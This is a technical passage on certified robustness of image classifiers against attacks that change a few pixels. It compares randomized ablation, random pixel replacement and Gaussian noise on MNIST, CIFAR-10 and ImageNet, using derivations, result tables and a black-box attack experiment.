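The only certified tests of filling in hidden parts of an input come from text. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) hides random words of a sentence, prompts a language model to complete it, and then classifies the completed sentence with the same model. The certificate covers attacks that replace up to a limited number of words. It remains valid because the completion depends only on the visible words and so counts as part of the base classifier. The same argument would cover a model that fills in pixels.

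Its follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), reports that when few words are hidden, filling them in works better than deleting the markers and classifying the remaining words. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments hide between 85% and 99% of the pixels, so if images behave like text, omitting the hidden pixels is more promising than guessing them.

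## Measured certified radius against the fraction of pixels kept

The number of retained pixels k limits the certified radius, however good the base classifier is. A larger k makes the ablated images easier to classify but lowers this limit, so the radius peaks at some intermediate k.

### The ceiling set by a unanimous vote

Once Δ reaches one half, even a unanimous vote fails both conditions, so a radius of r can be certified only if more than half of the copies show none of the r changed pixels.

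Each changed pixel is hidden in a fraction 1 − k/d of the copies, so all r are hidden in roughly (1 − k/d)^r of them. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives

r ≈ ln 2 / (−ln(1 − k/d)) ≈ 0.69 · d/k.

Both steps err slightly on the high side. In the exact product for Δ, every factor after the first is smaller than 1 − k/d, and −ln(1 − x) is a little larger than x. The exact ceiling is the largest r for which Δ is still below one half:

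| Setting | 0.69 · d/k | Exact ceiling | Δ at the ceiling | Δ one pixel further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 45 | 12.1 | 11 | 0.480 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 14.2 | 13 | 0.480 | 0.506 |
| ImageNet, k = 1,000 | 34.8 | 34 | 0.496 | 0.506 |

Sampling does not lower the maximum certifiable radius any further at any of the 29 settings that Levine and Feizi tested, even though the lower bound on the vote share is only 99.97% after 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.05.

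Certified accuracy must be zero beyond the ceiling. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 86.1% of MNIST images against four changed pixels at k = 100, where the ceiling is five, and none against eight. When Jia and colleagues raised k, leaving more pixels visible, accuracy on unaltered images rose, but certified accuracy reached zero after fewer changes.

### MNIST: a peak at eight pixels

The table gives the MNIST results of Levine and Feizi, all certified with the majority condition. The ceilings in the last column follow from the formula for Δ.

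| k | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32 | none | 101 |
| 10 | 74.90 | 0 | 52 |
| 15 | 86.09 | 0 | 35 |
| 20 | 90.29 | 3 | 26 |
| 25 | 93.05 | 5 | 21 |
| 30 | 94.68 | 7 | 17 |
| 35 | 95.40 | 7 | 15 |
| 40 | 96.27 | 8 | 13 |
| 45 | 96.72 | 8 | 11 |
| 50 | 97.16 | 7 | 10 |
| 55 | 97.41 | 7 | 9 |
| 60 | 97.78 | 7 | 8 |
| 65 | 98.05 | 6 | 7 |
| 70 | 98.18 | 6 | 7 |
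| 75 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| 80 | 98.37 | 5 | 6 |
| 85 | 98.57 | 5 | 6 |
| 90 | 98.58 | 5 | 5 |
| 95 | 98.73 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 98.75 | 4 | 5 |

Accuracy rises with k throughout, while the median radius rises to 8 pixels at k = 40 and 45 and then falls. Levine and Feizi preferred k = 45 to k = 40 because its accuracy is higher. At k = 5 the largest radius that could be certified is 101 pixels, but the classifier is right on fewer than half of the images, so it has no median radius.

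At k = 45, where the certified radius peaks, the smoothed classifier is only 2.4 percentage points less accurate on MNIST than an ordinary convolutional network, which reaches about 99.1%.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The same experiments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 400 ImageNet images gave these results:

| Dataset | k | Retained fraction | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
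|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.41 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.9% | 74.21 | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.25 | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 9.8% | 80.91 | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 125 | 12.2% | 83.25 | 5 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.22 | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.75 | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.00 | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.50 | 11 | 17 |

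The guarantee lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on MNIST. Without it, the CIFAR-10 network classified 93.02% of the images correctly and the ImageNet network 76.15%, so both lose about 15 points at the best k. Levine and Feizi argue that the CIFAR-10 classifier may still be usable, since practical defences against sparse attacks are often less than 90% accurate on that dataset.

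The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. With 400 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. At k = 1,000, certified accuracy falls by roughly one point per pixel around the median, so another sample of images could easily move the median by two to four pixels. Accuracy at k = 2,000 is higher than at k = 1,000 by only six images. Levine and Feizi tested only three values of k, each double the last, so the best k for ImageNet may lie between them.

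### Why the radius rises and then falls

At small k, the accuracy of the base classifier limits the radius. On CIFAR-10 at k = 25, for example, the median radius is far below the ceiling, which is the largest radius the proof allows. At k = 100 and above, the median equals the ceiling because more than half of the test images have enough votes for that radius, so even a perfect base classifier could not raise the median.

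Levine and Feizi explain the peak in similar terms. When k is small, the share of correctly labeled copies grows fast enough with k to make up for the faster growth of Δ. Once k is large enough that the base classifier labels most copies correctly, increasing k further improves its accuracy little, but each changed pixel still appears in more copies.

On MNIST, the gain in vote share from keeping more pixels shrinks quickly. The median certified radius of 3 at k = 20 means that the median image's estimated vote share is between 57.5% and 59.8%. At k = 45 the share is between 87.8% and 91.4%, about 30 points higher. At k = 100 it is at least 92.1%, but at most about 12 points above the share at k = 45.

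Both effects appear when the number of certified pixels is fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the MNIST experiments and reported how many images had a certified radius of at least eight pixels. The table compares their results with the vote share that the majority condition requires at that radius.

| k | Share needed for 8 pixels | Images that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.8% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 68.8% | 34.4% |
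| 30 | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| 40 | 84.4% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 91.1% | 49.8% |
| 60 | 97.3% | 35.3% |

At k = 10 the required share of votes is low, but few images reach it because ten pixels are rarely enough to recognize a digit. At k = 60 the base classifier is much more accurate, but a label needs almost every vote. At k = 65 no share is enough, because Δ is just above one half.

The peak is also quite flat. At k = 50, 4,977 of the 10,000 test images were certified at a radius of eight, 23 short of half, so the median was 7 instead of 8. The whole-pixel medians therefore make the difference between k = 45 and k = 50 look larger than it is.

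### ImageNet images that the classifier gets right

The overall ImageNet medians depend mostly on how many images were misclassified. Levine and Feizi therefore also reported the median radius among images certified for the correct label, excluding those marked not applicable (N/A).

| k | Median over all images | Median over certified images | Ceiling | Share needed for the median over certified images |
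|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 63 | 69 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 33 | 34 | 98.5% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 97.8% |

Among the certified images, the median radius is within six pixels of the ceiling at k = 500 and within one pixel at the other two values of k. The vote is nearly unanimous for at least half of these images, although each copy shows only 1% to 4% of the pixels.

At k = 500, the median certified radius is 0 over all images and 63 over correctly classified images. The two differ so much because the classifier is right on barely more than half of the images. Fewer than half of all images have a radius of even one pixel, but about a quarter have a radius of at least 63. At k = 1,000, no image can be certified beyond 34 pixels. Of the three values of k, 1,000 certifies the most images against 16 changed pixels, and only 500 certifies any against 50.

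Excluding errors makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because the excluded images are the difficult ones and their number changes with k. The median radius of 63 pixels at k = 500 is computed over roughly half of the sample, and the median of 33 pixels at k = 1,000 over 61% of it. The median over certified images is therefore not enough to choose k, but it shows that the ceiling, not the vote, limits the radius for most images that the classifier recognizes.

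### Why 2% of the pixels is enough on ImageNet

In the 2019 experiments, the best retained fraction was about 5% to 6% on MNIST, 5% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The fraction limits how large a radius can be certified, but what the base classifier can recognize depends more on how many pixels are visible and how they are spread out.

A thousand random pixels in a 224-by-224 image are about seven pixels apart on average. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the network can infer something about the hidden pixels from the visible ones nearby. A complete CIFAR-10 image has almost the same number of pixels, 1,024, although a random scatter is harder to read than a regular grid. The best MNIST copies keep 45 pixels, about as many as a seven-by-seven grid. Keeping only 2% of an MNIST image would leave about 16 pixels, and the nearest tested setting, k = 15,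 has a median radius of zero.

Keeping 5% of the pixels on ImageNet would leave about 2,500 visible and limit the certified radius to 13, below the median of 16 that Levine and Feizi measured at 2%. In a larger image, many pixels can stay visible while almost all of those that an attacker changes are hidden.

Dividing the approximate ceiling by d gives the largest radius as a share of the image:

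r/d ≈ 0.69/k.

As a share of the image, the ceiling depends only on 1/k, because the number of pixels d cancels out. From MNIST to ImageNet, d grows by a factor of 64 and the best k by a factor of 22. The ceiling in pixels depends on d/k, so it rises about threefold, from 11 to 34, while its share of the image falls from 1.4% to 0.07%.

The measured medians follow the same pattern:

| Dataset | Best k | Median certified radius | Share of the image |
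|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 8 | 1.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7 | 0.68% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16 | 0.03% |

The ImageNet radius could cover 1% of the image only if the ceiling were at least 502 pixels, which would require a k of no more than about 69. The base classifier would then have to choose among 1,000 classes from 69 pixels. The networks of 2019 were far from able to do this, since the smoothed classifier is already wrong on nearly half of the images at k = 500.

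A radius in pixels also depends on the image's resolution. Doubling an image's height and width without adding detail gives it four times as many pixels, but a copy with the same k contains about the same information. The ceiling on the radius is therefore four times as high, even though the same share of the picture is protected. Levine and Feizi make a related point about CIFAR-10, whose images are complex but small, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label.

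The ImageNet median of 16 pixels is therefore larger than the MNIST median of 8 but covers much less of the picture. Eight pixels in a row span more than a quarter of the width of an MNIST image, while 16 span 7% of the width of an ImageNet image. The number of pixels is the relevant measure if each pixel is equally hard to change whatever the image size, but the share is more relevant if the attacker can cover a fixed part of the picture.

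### A rerun with fewer visible pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd certified each network twice in the rerun that gave a median of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, once with the majority condition and once with Jia and colleagues' version of the runner-up condition. They used α = 0.0001 and tested more values of k on CIFAR-10 than the 2019 experiments did. The accuracy in the table comes from the runner-up condition.

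| Dataset | k | Accuracy (%) | Median, majority condition | Median, runner-up condition | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 84.08 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.05 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.11 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 72.79 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 69.72 | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.08 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 64.74 | 3 | 10 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 61.71 | 0 | 10 | 68 |
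| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 57.83 | 0 | 8 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 51.84 | 0 | 3 | 132 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.75 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| MNIST | 60 | 97.78 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.68 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 40 | 96.13 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| MNIST | 30 | 94.47 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.09 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.07 | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| MNIST | 15 | 85.24 | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| MNIST | 10 | 74.69 | 0 | 6 | 52 |

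With the majority condition, the rerun confirms the earlier results, even though it used new networks, a different number of sampled copies and a different α. The best medians are again 7 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on MNIST. At the values of k that both experiments cover, the medians are the same on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the rerun's median is one pixel higher at four of the 20 values and equal at the rest.

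With the runner-up condition, the best median certified radius is 10 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It occurs at k = 25 on MNIST, with an accuracy of 93.1%, and first occurs at k = 15 on CIFAR-10. These values of k are much smaller than the best ones from 2019, and show 3.2% of an MNIST digit and 1.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 therefore seemed to need at least 5% partly because of how votes were counted.

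In these results, larger certified radii come with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reducing k from 75 to 15 raises the median certified radius from 7 to 10 pixels but lowers accuracy by 13.4 points. On MNIST, reducing k from 45 to 25 raises the median by two pixels and lowers accuracy by 3.6 points. An intermediate value, such as k = 35 on CIFAR-10, gives a median of 9 and an accuracy of 69.7%.

The accuracies under the majority condition are higher than those in the table, by up to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on MNIST. Training is identical for the two versions, so the difference probably comes from how each procedure counts votes and decides when to abstain.

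### Better estimates and smaller k work together

Jia and colleagues found that their radius formula makes a negligible difference. This seems to contradict the rerun, in which their method raised the median from 7 pixels to 10.

Jia and colleagues' method, however, makes two changes. Its formula differs only in rounding the vote shares, and it uses SimuEM to compute separate bounds on the rivals' shares. They compared the two formulas using the same estimates, so their remark applies only to the rounding.

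The CIFAR-10 medians separate the effect of the estimates from that of k:

| | Majority condition | Runner-up condition |
|---|---|---|
| k = 75 | 7 | 7 |
| k = 15 | 3 | 10 |

At k = 75, better estimates of the rivals' shares do not change the median radius. Reducing k to 15 without better estimates lowers it by four pixels. The median reaches 10 pixels only with both changes. A comparison at the 2019 values of k would have missed most of this improvement. Jia and colleagues compared at k = 50, where the gain in the rerun is one pixel.

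The estimates matter much more at small k. Suppose, for example, that at k = 15 the correct label has 55% of the votes and the strongest rival has 26%, and ignore estimation error in these shares. The majority condition requires Δ to be below 5%, which certifies three pixels. The lead is 29 points, so the runner-up condition requires Δ to be below 14.5%, which certifies ten. These radii are the two medians in the table.

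If the correct label has 92% of the votes at k = 75, the majority condition certifies seven pixels. The rivals share only 8%, so the way their votes are divided matters little. The runner-up condition also certifies seven pixels if the strongest rival has 4%, and it would certify only eight even if every rival had a negligible share.

A copy with few pixels is often ambiguous, and the base classifier's mistakes on such copies are spread over several labels. The majority condition counts these mistakes as if they all went to one rival label. This loses the most radius where the ceiling is high and each additional certified pixel needs little extra margin. Once k is large enough for the median to reach the ceiling, the two conditions give the same median, because they have the same ceiling.

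The ten-pixel medians come from simultaneous estimates of the vote shares and from trying values of k that looked too small under the majority condition. Apart from the rounding, they need no new theorem about ablation, because Levine and Feizi had already stated the runner-up condition in 2019.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did not include ImageNet, so the best k for it under the runner-up condition is unknown. The condition should help at small k, because the losing votes can spread out more with 1,000 classes. But an overall median above zero requires an accuracy of at least 50%, and at k = 500 the classifier is only just above that. Any improvement in the median would probably come from a k between 500 and 1,000, while a smaller k could still raise certified accuracy at large radii.

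### The best k for a given number of pixels

The best k depends on how many changed pixels the guarantee should cover, and a median does not show this. Hammoudeh and Lowd reported certified accuracy at a range of radii for ten values of k on each dataset. The table gives the best of the ten under the runner-up condition.

| Dataset | Changed pixels | Best k tested | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
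| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 10 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 5 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52 | 2 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 104 | 2 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 130 | 2 | 7.0 |
| MNIST | 4 | 60 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | 8 | 40 | 62.4 |
| MNIST | 12 | 20 | 39.4 |
| MNIST | 20 | 10 | 17.9 |
| MNIST | 32 | 5 | 11.5 |
| MNIST | 40 | 3 | 11.3 |

The best k is smaller for a larger radius because the ceiling on the certified radius falls as k grows. On CIFAR-10, 47.5% of the images have a guarantee against 13 changed pixels at k = 10, and 27.0% do at k = 50, where the ceiling is 13.

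A high ceiling on the certified radius does not help when too few pixels are kept. With k = 1, each ablated copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps one pixel, and the ceiling is 511 pixels, about half of the image. The smoothed classifier still gets 19.6% of images right, about twice the rate of random guessing, but it certifies only 6.5% against 130 changed pixels.

A classifier that always returns the same label withstands any attack and is right on every image with that label. Hammoudeh and Lowd included this baseline, which certifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 11.35% of MNIST images at every radius. Ablation is barely better than the baseline at 104 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and at 32 on MNIST. It is worse at 130 on CIFAR-10 and at 40 on MNIST, even with the best k they tested.

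## Measured comparisons of ablation with random pixel replacement

Levine and Feizi made the first comparison in 2019, between their best median certified radii and medians they derived from the published results of Lee and colleagues.

| Dataset | Random pixel replacement | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1 channel | 16 pixels |

The ImageNet figure for replacement counts changed channels, while the one for ablation counts changed pixels. Each pixel has three channels, and replacement certified only 33.8% of the images against three changed channels, so its median radius in whole pixels is zero. Ablation's radius of 16 pixels allows up to 48 changed channels.

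The MNIST images also differ. Lee and colleagues turned every pixel black or white, using a threshold halfway between the two, while Levine and Feizi kept the grey levels. A radius of 4 certified on the black-and-white images also holds for a classifier that takes the grey image and applies the threshold itself, because changing r grey pixels changes at most r pixels of the black-and-white version.

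The differences in training are harder to discount. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network for 30 passes through the data, and Levine and Feizi trained a five-layer network for 400. On ImageNet, both groups used ResNet50, but Lee and colleagues trained for 90 passes and Levine and Feizi for 36. Longer training probably helped ablation on MNIST and replacement on ImageNet.

Tuning may have weakened replacement's results on MNIST. Lee and colleagues tried seven keep probabilities κ from 0.72 to 0.96 and chose 0.8 because it did best under the Gaussian certificate, not their own. At κ = 0.8 a label needs 99.3% of the votes to withstand four flipped pixels, and at κ = 0.72 it would need 95.9%. More images might have reached the lower share, although the base classifier would have had to classify images with 28% of the pixels flipped instead of 20%. Levine and Feizi chose k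 from 20 values by the median certified robustness on the test images themselves. That median changes little near its peak, so this choice can have improved ablation's result by at most one pixel.

### Three schemes on 500 images

Jia and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison of replacement, ablation and Gaussian noise. They tested 500 images from each dataset, with the same number of copies and the same α for every method. The base classifiers were a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. All three methods use only the winning label's share of the votes.

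| Changed pixels | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, replacement | CIFAR-10, ablation | ImageNet, Gaussian noise | ImageNet, replacement | ImageNet, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 18.8 | 70.4 | 22.6 | 33.8 | 60.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 19.6 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 67.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 64.6 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 58.6 |

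With 500 images, the standard error of each figure is at most about two percentage points, and the smallest gap between ablation and either of the other two methods is 26 points.

The tuning favoured the two noise methods. For each number of changed pixels, Jia and colleagues reported the best of five noise levels, chosen on the same test images. Ablation used one setting throughout, k = 50 on CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 on ImageNet.

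Lee and colleagues' own ImageNet results were similarly weak, so careless retraining by a competing group does not appear to explain the low figures for replacement and Gaussian noise. For three channels, they reported 33.8% for replacement and 22.6% for Gaussian noise, exactly the one-pixel figures in the table. For six channels, they reported 19.0% and 15.4%, close to the two-pixel figures.

Gaussian noise has zero certified accuracy at five pixels on ImageNet because of the sample size. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, even a unanimous vote only shows that the winning class's share is at least about 99.993%. At the largest noise level, σ = 1, that gives a Euclidean radius of 3.81, but covering five pixels with three color channels each requires √15, or 3.87. About 130,000 unanimous copies would have been enough, so the true figure is between zero and the 8.8% at four pixels.

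This comparison still puts replacement at one disadvantage. Lee and colleagues randomize each colour channel separately, so one changed pixel counts as three changes, and at κ = 0.1 the label needs 76.1% of the votes to withstand it. The label would need only 60.0% if the method kept or replaced whole pixels, drawing the false colour from all 16.8 million possible ones. Neither group tested this variant on ImageNet. Part of the gap on colour images may therefore come from randomizing channels separately, which a user of replacement could change. This cannot explain any of the gap on MNIST, where each pixel has only one value.

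### Replacement against Gaussian noise

Lee and colleagues designed random replacement to improve on Gaussian noise against attacks that change a few values, and it did so in their own experiments. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with changes counted in pixels on black-and-white MNIST and in channels on ImageNet.

| Changed values | MNIST, replacement | MNIST, Gaussian noise | ImageNet, replacement | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
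|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 52.4 | 25.2 | 27.4 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 35.7 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 13.8 |

The MNIST median only narrowly reaches 4. Certified accuracy barely falls between three and four flipped pixels because the required vote share rises only from 99.2% to 99.3%, but at five pixels certified accuracy drops well below half.

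On ImageNet, each entry for replacement is the best result from five keep probabilities κ, and no single κ does well against every number of changed channels. With κ = 0.4, the method certified 53.8% of the images against one changed channel but none against four, because the label would need a larger share of the copies than a sample of 100,000 can prove. With κ = 0.2, it certified 17.6% against seven changed channels but only 44.8% against one.

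Replacement's lead over Gaussian noise does not hold for larger attacks. Lee and colleagues' ImageNet table ends at seven changed channels, little more than two pixels. Jia and colleagues found that Gaussian noise certified more images than replacement against two and three changed pixels on CIFAR-10, and against three on ImageNet. The differences are 7 to 19 images, so the two methods are roughly level at these sizes, and both are far behind ablation.

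### How much of the image each copy carries

Levine and Feizi attribute ablation's advantage to its preserving more information about the image. Assuming every possible image is equally likely, they calculated the mutual information between an ImageNet image and its altered copy, which is the number of bits one learns about the original by seeing the copy. At the same required vote share of 0.596, this is 116,168 bits for an ablated copy and about 50,590 bits for a copy under replacement with κ = 0.1.

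Each of the 14,521 values visible under ablation has 256 equally likely levels and carries 8 bits.

For replacement, the information per value is

8 + κ log₂ κ + (1 − κ) log₂((1 − κ)/255).

It is easier to see where the bits go if we split this into three parts.

- If a marker showed which values were genuine, one value in ten would deliver its 8 bits, an average of 0.8.
- Not knowing whether a value is genuine costs 0.469 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.
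- A false value is never equal to the true one, so it rules out one level of 256. This returns 0.005 bits on average.

The result is 0.336 bits per value, which gives Levine and Feizi's total when multiplied by the image's 150,528 channel values. The lack of a marker for replaced pixels by itself removes 59% of the information in the genuine values.

The calculation is correct for images of pure static, but photographs have large areas of similar colour, where false values are easier to spot. If a patch of 100 values all have the same level and one value in ten is kept, about ten values show the true level, while each false level appears 0.35 times on average. A classifier could identify the true level almost every time, so the marker would add almost nothing. The marker matters much more in a patch of ten values. Ablation shows at least one genuine value in 65% of copies. Under replacement,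 the true level has to appear at least twice to stand out, which happens in 26% of copies.

Comparing the bit counts with the measured accuracies is a stronger test, and the bit counts fail it. The table lists the bits per ImageNet copy, under the same assumption, next to the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Setting | Genuine values | Bits per copy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, κ = 0.1 | 10% | 51,000 | 35.0 |
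| Replacement, κ = 0.2 | 20% | 133,000 | 52.4 |
| Replacement, κ = 0.3 | 30% | 229,000 | 59.2 |
| Replacement, κ = 0.4 | 40% | 336,000 | 65.0 |
| Replacement, κ = 0.5 | 50% | 452,000 | 66.6 |
| Ablation, k = 500 | 1% | 12,000 | 52.75 |
| Ablation, k = 1,000 | 2% | 24,000 | 61.0 |
| Ablation, k = 2,000 | 4% | 48,000 | 62.5 |

(The accuracies for replacement count only images whose correct label provably has a majority. Those for ablation do not require a majority, but at k = 1,000 the stricter count also gives 61%.)

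Ablation with 24,000 bits was more accurate than replacement with 229,000. Telling 1,000 classes apart takes only about 10 bits, so both schemes keep enough information in principle. They probably differ in how easily a convolutional network can use it. A window of seven by seven pixels holds 147 channel values. With κ = 0.1, about 15 are genuine, and the other 132 are random numbers that enter the network's weighted sums at full strength. Under ablation, the hidden values enter as zeros. Levine and Feizi are therefore right that the marker matters, but the factor of about two in their calculation does not measure how much it matters.

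On black-and-white images the result depends on the vote share at which one compares the schemes. For MNIST-sized images and an attacker who flips four pixels:

| Vote share needed | Ablation, visible pixels | Ablation, bits | Replacement, κ | Replacement, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.1% | 45 | 45 | 0.57 | 11 |
| 99.3% | 122 | 122 | 0.80 | 218 |

Replacement gives the classifier more of the image than ablation does when the label may need nearly every vote, but ablation gives it four times as much as replacement when the label needs only 71%. Digits are recognizable from 45 pixels, so ablation can work at the lower vote share. This fits ablation's larger median radius on MNIST better than a comparison at a single vote share does.

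### Turning an ablated copy into a noisy one

With 256 levels and a small κ, the two certificates require almost the same vote shares, because the attacker's value rarely appears by chance in a copy of the original image.

Randomly ablated copies can be turned into copies under random pixel replacement by filling in the hidden values. If each value is visible independently with probability 9.65%, and each hidden value is filled with a level drawn uniformly at random from all 256, then each value equals the original with probability 10% and every other level is equally likely. This is random pixel replacement with κ = 0.1. Any base classifier for replacement can therefore be used for ablation, with the same vote shares, if the hidden values are filled in first. The ablation certificate remains valid because the random levels do not depend on the values they replace.

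The table compares the share that a label needs under each certificate.

| Changed values | Replacement, κ = 0.1 | Ablation, 9.65% visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.65% | 59.65% |
| 2 | 68.30% | 68.36% |
| 3 | 76.06% | 76.24% |
| 4 | 83.02% | 83.35% |

Ablation can thus copy any replacement classifier at κ = 0.1 and lose at most a third of a percentage point for up to four changes. Replacement can't copy ablation in the same way, because nobody can recover the marker with certainty from a noisy copy. The measured gap must then come from the base classifiers, which can do more with the marker than without it, and from the choice between channels and whole pixels.

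The construction is less useful when κ is large, because ablation with the matching fraction visible can certify only a few changes and would have to hide more of the image to certify more. With two levels and κ = 0.8, the matching fraction is 60%, and ablation cannot certify even one change, although replacement needs only 87.5% of the votes to do so.

### Where replacement is the better choice

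Binary data are therefore the best case for replacement. On the Cora-ML word table, Bojchevski and colleagues used the same type of graph network for both schemes. Replacement performed almost the same as ablation when they flipped zeros and ones at equal rates, and did much better only when they flipped ones more often. Scholten and colleagues cite this work as showing that additive noise is better than ablation for individual attributes.

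Ablation cannot simply adopt the same trick, because its proof requires the choice of hidden positions to be independent of the input. If the method hid 1s more often than 0s, an attacker who changed an entry would also change how often that entry was visible.

Random replacement also needs no special symbol for missing pixels, so any existing network accepts the altered images without a new first layer. *RS-Del* (2023), which certifies sequence classifiers, uses ablation as a baseline but finds the doubled-channel encoding unsuitable for discrete sequences. It instead adds a null value to the set of possible elements and scales the number of retained elements with the length of the input.

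The convenience is limited because a network that accepts noisy copies may still label them badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that under Gaussian noise, certified accuracy falls sharply if the base classifier was trained only on clean images. Each scheme therefore needs its own training or some other preparation, so a fair test cannot use one set of weights for both. It would have to match the architecture, data, training time and tuning effort.

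Tightness does not separate the schemes, since each certificate is tight for its own randomization.

### Later baselines and denoising

Work since 2022 has mostly treated ablation as the method to outperform. In 2023, Hammoudeh and Lowd called it the state of the art among certified defences against sparse attacks, citing the version by Jia and colleagues. In 2024, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* compared its classifier with ablation under both the original certificate and the later one. In its comparisons with ablation, neither work tests whether random pixel replacement would perform as well if it used a stronger base classifier.

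Denoising is the obvious candidate for improving the replacement results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the approach for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise, cleans each copy, and a second model labels the cleaned image. The certificate treats the two models as a single base classifier. The replacement certificate allows the same arrangement. A denoiser that recognized false pixels by their neighbours would address the weakness that Levine and Feizi identified, and the 2019 results for replacement came from networks trained directly on the noisy copies.

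Denoising could considerably narrow the measured gap between replacement and ablation, but it could not give replacement a substantial lead on ordinary photographs with small κ. By the filling construction, the same denoiser and classifier would also work on ablated copies, with the same vote shares and nearly the same certificate. Ablation could also use a model that receives the locations of the missing pixels, which is easier than having to find the replaced ones first.

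## Attacks and exhaustive searches against the certified radius

The classifiers may withstand many more changed pixels than the proofs certify, because both proofs allow for base classifiers that behave far worse than any trained network is likely to. The true robust accuracy at r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which r pixels an attacker changes. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share, and accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. An exhaustive search finds the true value by trying every possible change, but the number of changes grows so fast with r that the search is practical only for one or two pixels.

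### A black-box attack on the MNIST classifier

Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier, with k = 45, using the Pointwise attack that Schott and colleagues published in 2019. This black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs. It adds black and white dots to the image at random until the label changes. It then restores the dots one at a time to their original values, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong, and stops when it can restore no more. Levine and Feizi ran it from ten random starts per image and kept the result with the fewest changed pixels.

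The smoothed classifier used 10,000 ablated copies of an image for each prediction. If an attack starts with 300 altered pixels, trying to restore each of them once takes three million network runs. Levine and Feizi therefore attacked only 275 test images. They counted an abstention as a successful attack, even if the correct label was still slightly ahead, so the altered images they show lie on the border between two classes.

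| MNIST classifier | Accuracy (%) | Median number of changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained against small changes to all pixels | 98.8 | 4 |
| Plain convolutional network | 99.1 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 10 |
| Plain network on black-and-white images | 98.5 | 11 |
| Generative classifier of Schott and colleagues | 99.0 | 16.5 |
| The same on black-and-white images | 99.0 | 22 |
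| Ablation, k = 45 | 96.7 | 31 |

The median for ablation is 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence and a certified median of 8. All figures except the one for ablation come from Schott and colleagues' experiments.

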